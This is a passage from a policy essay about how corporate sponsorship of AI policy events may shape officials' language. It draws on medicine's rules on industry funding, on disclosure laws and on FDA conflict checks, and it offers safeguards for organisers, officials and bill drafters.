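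| Explanation | Official's papers before the event | Offices that sent nobody | Earliest dated use | Successive drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor influence | Phrase missing | They adopt it later or less often | Sponsor's own material | Phrase enters after the event |
| Common cause | Phrase missing until the product or crisis | They adopt it just as fast | Varies, but use jumps after the product or crisis | Phrase enters many offices' drafts at about the same time |
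| Government leads | Phrase in the host's plans | Agencies under the same government adopt it too | An official text, at least for the new meaning | Companies' statements change after the official text |
| Prior agreement | Phrase or argument already there | Like-minded offices use it as much | The official's own earlier speeches, or a source they share with the sponsor | Little change after the event, though allies may introduce more bills |
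| Legal drafting | Phrase may be present | Their framings disappear too | Does not help | Slogans from all sides vanish as duties and procedures take over |

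## Rules for organisers, sponsors and officials

Researchers now have to guess at many things they could learn from contracts, drafts and attendance lists. The people who hold those records could publish them, and organisers could also keep sponsors from influencing the content. Medicine has tried both approaches for decades, with mixed results.

### How medicine separated sponsors from teaching

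Most American states require doctors to take courses to keep their licences. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) accredits the organisations that run many of these courses. It adopted rules on company funding in 1992, and the current version is its *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020).

The rules apply to companies whose main business is making or selling health products for patients. Such a company can help pay for a course but has no say over its subject, speakers or evaluation. Its staff can't plan or teach the course, with narrow exceptions such as showing how to use a device safely. The organiser and the company must sign an agreement before the course starts. The company's money can lower the fee for everyone, but it can't pay for attendees' travel or hotels, a restriction that would have ruled out the resort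 trips. Speakers must tell the organiser about every financial tie to such companies in the past two years, however small. No marketing is allowed in the room from 30 minutes before the teaching until 30 minutes after it.

ACCME can't accredit a drug company's subsidiary, whatever barriers separate the subsidiary from its parent. A similar rule for AI would exclude the ITI Institute if the rule treated a trade association like its member companies. ACCME's definition would not work for AI because it lists software developers among the organisations that can qualify.

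ACCME (2026) reported that 7.3% of courses and other activities received company support in 2025, but these activities accounted for 23% of doctors' participation. Companies gave $842 million in support, and organisers earned another $847 million from advertising and exhibition booths. Together, the two sources made up about 44% of organisers' income. ACCME does not assign booth income to particular courses, so the 7.3% excludes courses held next to drug companies' booths if they received no direct company support. Speakers' ties to industry were still the most common reason for ACCME to put an organiser on probation or demand a progress report.

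A 2008 report from the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation went much further, recommending an end to all company support for continuing medical education within five years, according to Community Catalyst's *Toolkit on Continuing Medical Education* (2013). ACCME's figures for 2025 show that company support continued. They don't show whether the teaching became less biased, because ACCME tracks money and compliance, not what speakers said.

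### For the organiser seeking funds

An organiser of AI events can adopt parts of this system without an accrediting body. The table compares five safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it costs | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding, where sponsors pay into one fund | Some sponsors give less or leave | They fund only subjects on which they all agree |
| No sponsor on the programme committee | Less access to companies' technical knowledge | Separate sponsored sessions, or consultants in place of staff |
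| Published contracts | Little money, but harder negotiations | A gift to the organiser's parent body |
| Paid places for critics | Fees and travel | A weak critic, or a bad slot |
| Open recordings | Editing, and less frank discussion | The real conversation moves to dinner |

Stanford's medical school tried a form of pooling when it banned company money for particular courses and accepted it only for general areas (Stanford School of Medicine, 2009). Soon afterwards Pfizer gave the university $3 million over three years. The university described the grant as coming "with no conditions", but it was for areas of "mutual interest" and Pfizer would pay it in stages as the project met milestones, according to MM+M's *Pfizer $3M Stanford CME grant comes with few strings attached* (2010). A university waiting for its next payment has a reason to keep the company happy, even if the company never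 comments on the curriculum.

Stanford School of Medicine later relaxed the rule. Its *Commercial Support of Continuing Medical Education Policy* (2014) let companies fund a named course if a committee approved it first. The school kept other limits stricter than ACCME's, including bans on exhibition booths and company-paid food.

Pooling sponsors' money helps most when the sponsors disagree with each other, which the companies at the painkiller meetings did not. For a session on data centre permits, the organiser of an AI event would need money from someone who might oppose construction, such as a residents' group or a foundation.

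Keeping sponsors off the programme committee is more important, but separate sponsored sessions can easily undermine it. Faggion (2026), in *Transparency and conflicts of interest disclosure at an international periodontology conference*, studied the May 2025 meeting of EuroPerio, a large conference for gum specialists, where dental companies sponsored 30 of the 74 main lectures. The organisers' procedures let companies propose the subjects, speakers and chairs for industry sessions, subject to the organisers' approval. Partners' sessions at the AI+ Expo may work similarly. The organiser of an AI event could let company engineers answer factual questions, since they often know the most, but should choose the engineers and write the questions.

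A published contract should state the amount, everything the sponsor gets in return, and whether the sponsor saw the draft programme. Such a contract would have shown whether Google's money bought its speaking slots at the Expo. ACCME requires organisers to keep accounts of company support, but they have to show these accounts only to the accreditor or the company that paid. Organisers of AI events should publish theirs, along with any gifts the sponsor made to the organiser's parent or sister bodies in the previous year.

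Critics often can't afford to attend. Paying fares and fees for five of them might cost $10,000, about a fifth of the price of the most expensive booth on SCSP's list. The organiser should let them choose their own subjects, which the liberal economists on Manne's course could not do.

Recordings need to be open to people who did not attend. EuroPerio's videos were available only to registered participants, so Faggion, who had not attended, watched them with a colleague who had. If a session has to stay closed so that people can speak freely, the organiser can still publish the slides and the speakers' names.

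An organiser who can adopt only two of these safeguards should probably keep sponsors off the programme committee, to limit their influence, and publish the contract, so that outsiders can check the terms.

### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

In 2010 Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which made drug and device companies report their payments to doctors, including meals, travel and speaking fees. Since September 2014 anyone has been able to look up a doctor's payments in a public database called Open Payments. Several studies have compared states that already had disclosure laws with states where the information was new.

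Few patients noticed when a public database of industry payments to doctors was released. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, surveyed 2,180 adults just before its release and again two years later. In the second survey, only 3% knew whether their own doctor had taken payments, and the database had not raised that share. Awareness that the information existed rose by almost ten percentage points in states without earlier disclosure laws relative to states with them, but about two-thirds of this difference came from falling awareness in the states with earlier laws. In an earlier survey, 1.5% of people had used the database.

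Disclosure may still have affected patients' trust. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, a survey study of 1,388 adults, found that disclosure was associated with people trusting their own doctors less, whether or not they knew of any payments. If disclosure caused this, doctors who had taken no payments lost trust too.

The evidence on how disclosure laws affect payments is mixed. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) followed four large drug companies from 2012 to 2019. After the national law took effect, the companies bought meals for fewer doctors in the newly covered states than the trend in Massachusetts and Minnesota would have predicted. The gap was almost 900 doctors a year in each comparison. Travel payments, which are closer to sponsored AI trips, showed no clear change in the main analysis.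 *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2017) found no significant average change in payments for diabetes drugs, though payments may have risen for the heaviest prescribers. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that disclosure was associated with more payments to orthopaedic surgeons, mostly food and drink, but of lower typical value.

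Prescribing is the outcome that matters most to patients. Matthew Chao and Ian Larkin compared doctors at Massachusetts teaching hospitals with similar doctors in four other states, before and after Massachusetts passed its own disclosure law. Prescriptions of marketed drugs fell by about 4%, but the doctors who received the most money did not change their prescribing, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*. Disclosure alone may not explain the 4% drop, because Massachusetts is also among the states that banned most gifts, according to Lexchin (2026), *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*.

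Bans seem to work better than disclosure. Lexchin cites a study in which new, expensive psychiatric drugs had market shares 39% to 83% lower in states with gift bans. Disclosure laws were associated with a much smaller reduction. States that ban gifts may have had more sceptical doctors to begin with, which could explain some of the difference.

Telling the audience about a speaker's interests also has limits. At EuroPerio, nearly half the speakers said nothing about their interests, and the others spent a median of seven seconds on them. *Assessment of Comprehensibility of Industry Conflicts of Interest and Disclosures* found that at a 2019 multiple sclerosis congress, speakers with no industry ties showed their disclosure slide for an average of six seconds, and those with the heaviest ties for 2.9 seconds. Lexchin writes that speakers who disclose an interest may exaggerate to make up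 for the audience's doubts, and that the audience may trust them more for having been honest.

Organisers of AI events should not expect a list of sponsors on a slide to protect anyone. The list is still worth publishing, because researchers and journalists can compare it with what officials later write.

### Conflict checks on drug advisers

Officials can also get expert advice without relying on a sponsor's guest list. The FDA's advisory committees meet in public, and the agency checks members' finances first. A March 2026 GAO report covered 17 meetings about painkillers and related subjects between June 2018 and May 2025, for which the FDA sent members 496 invitations. On 15 occasions a member had to stay out or chose not to take part. The FDA gave one waiver for a financial conflict, to a member with between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. It also let members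 take part seven times despite ties that might have made them look biased.

Members stayed out about 3% of the time. This may be because the FDA invites few people with conflicts or because its checks are lenient, and outsiders can't tell which because the agency has not published how it decides. It withdrew its old guidance in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance. GAO recommended that the agency set a time frame for the new guidance and publish its current method in the meantime, and the health department agreed.

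The FDA's checks are looser for other participants in advisory committee meetings than for committee members. Guest speakers have to declare their interests, but the FDA can let them speak without a formal waiver. Members of the public don't have to declare anything, though most did, and several said that the company whose drug was under review had paid for their travel. The FDA also holds "expert panels", which its officials say fall outside the law on advisory committees, and GAO did not review them. An agency that adopts strict rules for AI advisers should also apply them to its workshops and panels, because companies will otherwise send people to those events instead.

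### For the official with an invitation

Officials tend to think that sponsors influence other people. Lexchin cites a survey of trainee doctors in which 61% thought gifts did not affect them, but only 16% thought the same of their colleagues. An official who feels sure of being immune should still ask a few questions before accepting:

- Who funds the organiser and its parent, and does any of them want a decision from my office?
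- Who chose the speakers, and will anyone argue the other side?
- Could my office pay for the travel, or could I read the slides instead?
- Would I be comfortable if a newspaper printed the invitation and the bill?

The most useful note is a paragraph the official writes before the event, describing the problem in the words they would use then. This gives a baseline, as the House travel forms did by accident. Afterwards the official should save the agenda and slides, and list any new phrase with its speaker, the speaker's employer and the meaning given to it. If the phrase later goes into a memo, the official can note its source in a comment. This takes perhaps half an hour and also protects the official, since the notes may show that the office was already using the phrase.

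Gift rules differ between governments, and those for Congress do not apply to federal agencies. An agency employee can generally accept a gift worth up to $20 at a time, and up to $50 a year from one source. To attend a conference for free, an employee usually needs an ethics official to decide in writing that attending serves the agency, and the event must bring together many people with a range of views. A meeting of 40 people chosen by the organiser may well not qualify. Free entry does not include flights or hotels, which the agency can accept under a separate law if it approves them in advance.

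In Britain, the Civil Service Code forbids officials from accepting gifts or hospitality that others might reasonably think would compromise their judgement. Ministers must not accept anything that might appear to put them under an obligation. To keep a gift worth more than £140, they must pay the amount above that limit. Since late 2024 the government has promised a monthly register of ministers' gifts and hospitality.

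### Objections to stricter rules

Strict rules could leave officials with fewer events and less expertise. The FDA held very few advisory meetings in 2025 and 2026, saying it wanted to avoid undue industry influence, according to a STAT News report summarised by the National Center for Health Research. But an agency that cancels public meetings still hears from companies in private, where nobody else can answer them. Agencies can also reduce conflicts of interest without cancelling meetings. The committee that advises the US government on vaccines kept meeting while its rate of conflicts fell from nearly 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, according to research reported by PharmaVoice.

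Banning company speakers would sacrifice more expertise in AI than in medicine. A hospital doctor with no ties to a drug's maker can still know a great deal about the drug, but few people outside an AI company have studied its newest model. A ban would therefore be a mistake. It is better to let company speakers take part and have someone else choose the questions.

Small groups have a fair complaint about paperwork. Thomas Stossel of Harvard Medical School predicted in Relias Media's *New disclosure requirements could have some unintended consequences* that the payment rules would most harm smaller, innovative companies. Cheng and colleagues cite an official estimate that the Act costs industry $180 million a year. That is about 2% of the $8.4 billion that companies paid doctors in 2017, but a small firm can't spread the cost as a large one can. For AI events, a one-page form and an exemption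 for sponsorships below, say, $1,000 would remove most of the burden. The limit should apply to a sponsor's total for the year, so that sponsors can't avoid disclosure by splitting a large payment into small ones.

The last objection is that hardly anyone reads disclosures. *Evaluating Open Payments* argues that people ignore information when they don't know what to do with it, and that consumers should not have to interpret payment data. This is a good reason not to rely on disclosure as the main safeguard. But a database can be useful even if patients never open it. Much of the evidence that disclosure had little effect comes from Open Payments itself, and without the travel forms nobody would know who went to Austin.

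### For the drafter who finds an industry phrase

A drafter who finds a phrase like "patchwork of state laws" in a text can test it without knowing who put it there. The drafter defines the phrase, names who gains if it stays vague, rewrites the sentence more plainly, and sees what changes.

Suppose a draft bill includes the sentence "To prevent a patchwork of state laws, no state may regulate artificial intelligence for three years." "Patchwork" could mean at least four things, and each needs a different remedy.

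| Possible meaning | Plainer wording | Remedy that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| The laws contradict each other | "A company can't obey one state's law without breaking another's" | Override the clauses that conflict |
| The laws ask for the same thing in different ways | "A company must report one incident on several forms" | One federal form that every state accepts |
| The laws cover different subjects | "Some states regulate hiring software and others regulate chatbots for children" | Possibly none |
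| The laws are too strict | "One state requires audits that companies think cost too much" | A debate about audits |

The vagueness of "patchwork" most helps companies that want to remove state laws without a federal replacement, because the word makes any set of laws sound accidental. The cost of following many laws may be a real problem for small firms. Supporters of a strict national law can also use the word, so readers can't tell from it alone which side wrote a sentence.

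The drafter can then look for actual conflicts. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives large AI developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives them 72 hours. A company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines, so they do not conflict. The plainer sentence would be: "A developer that reports an incident to the federal government within 72 hours does not have to report it again to a state." That prevents duplicate reports and leaves states free to regulate chatbots for children. If the bill's sponsor objects that this is too narrow, duplicate reports were not the main concern.

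Opponents of a federal override often call the states "laboratories of democracy", and the drafter should test that phrase in the same way. A state is a useful laboratory only if somebody measures what its law does, so a plainer text would include funding for that measurement.

"Light-touch regulation" usually fails the first step of the test because it could mean fewer duties, smaller fines or fewer inspections. A drafter who means fewer duties can write that companies with under 50 employees file one report a year, and legislators can then debate the number. If a phrase passes the test, drafters need not remove it just because a company used it first.
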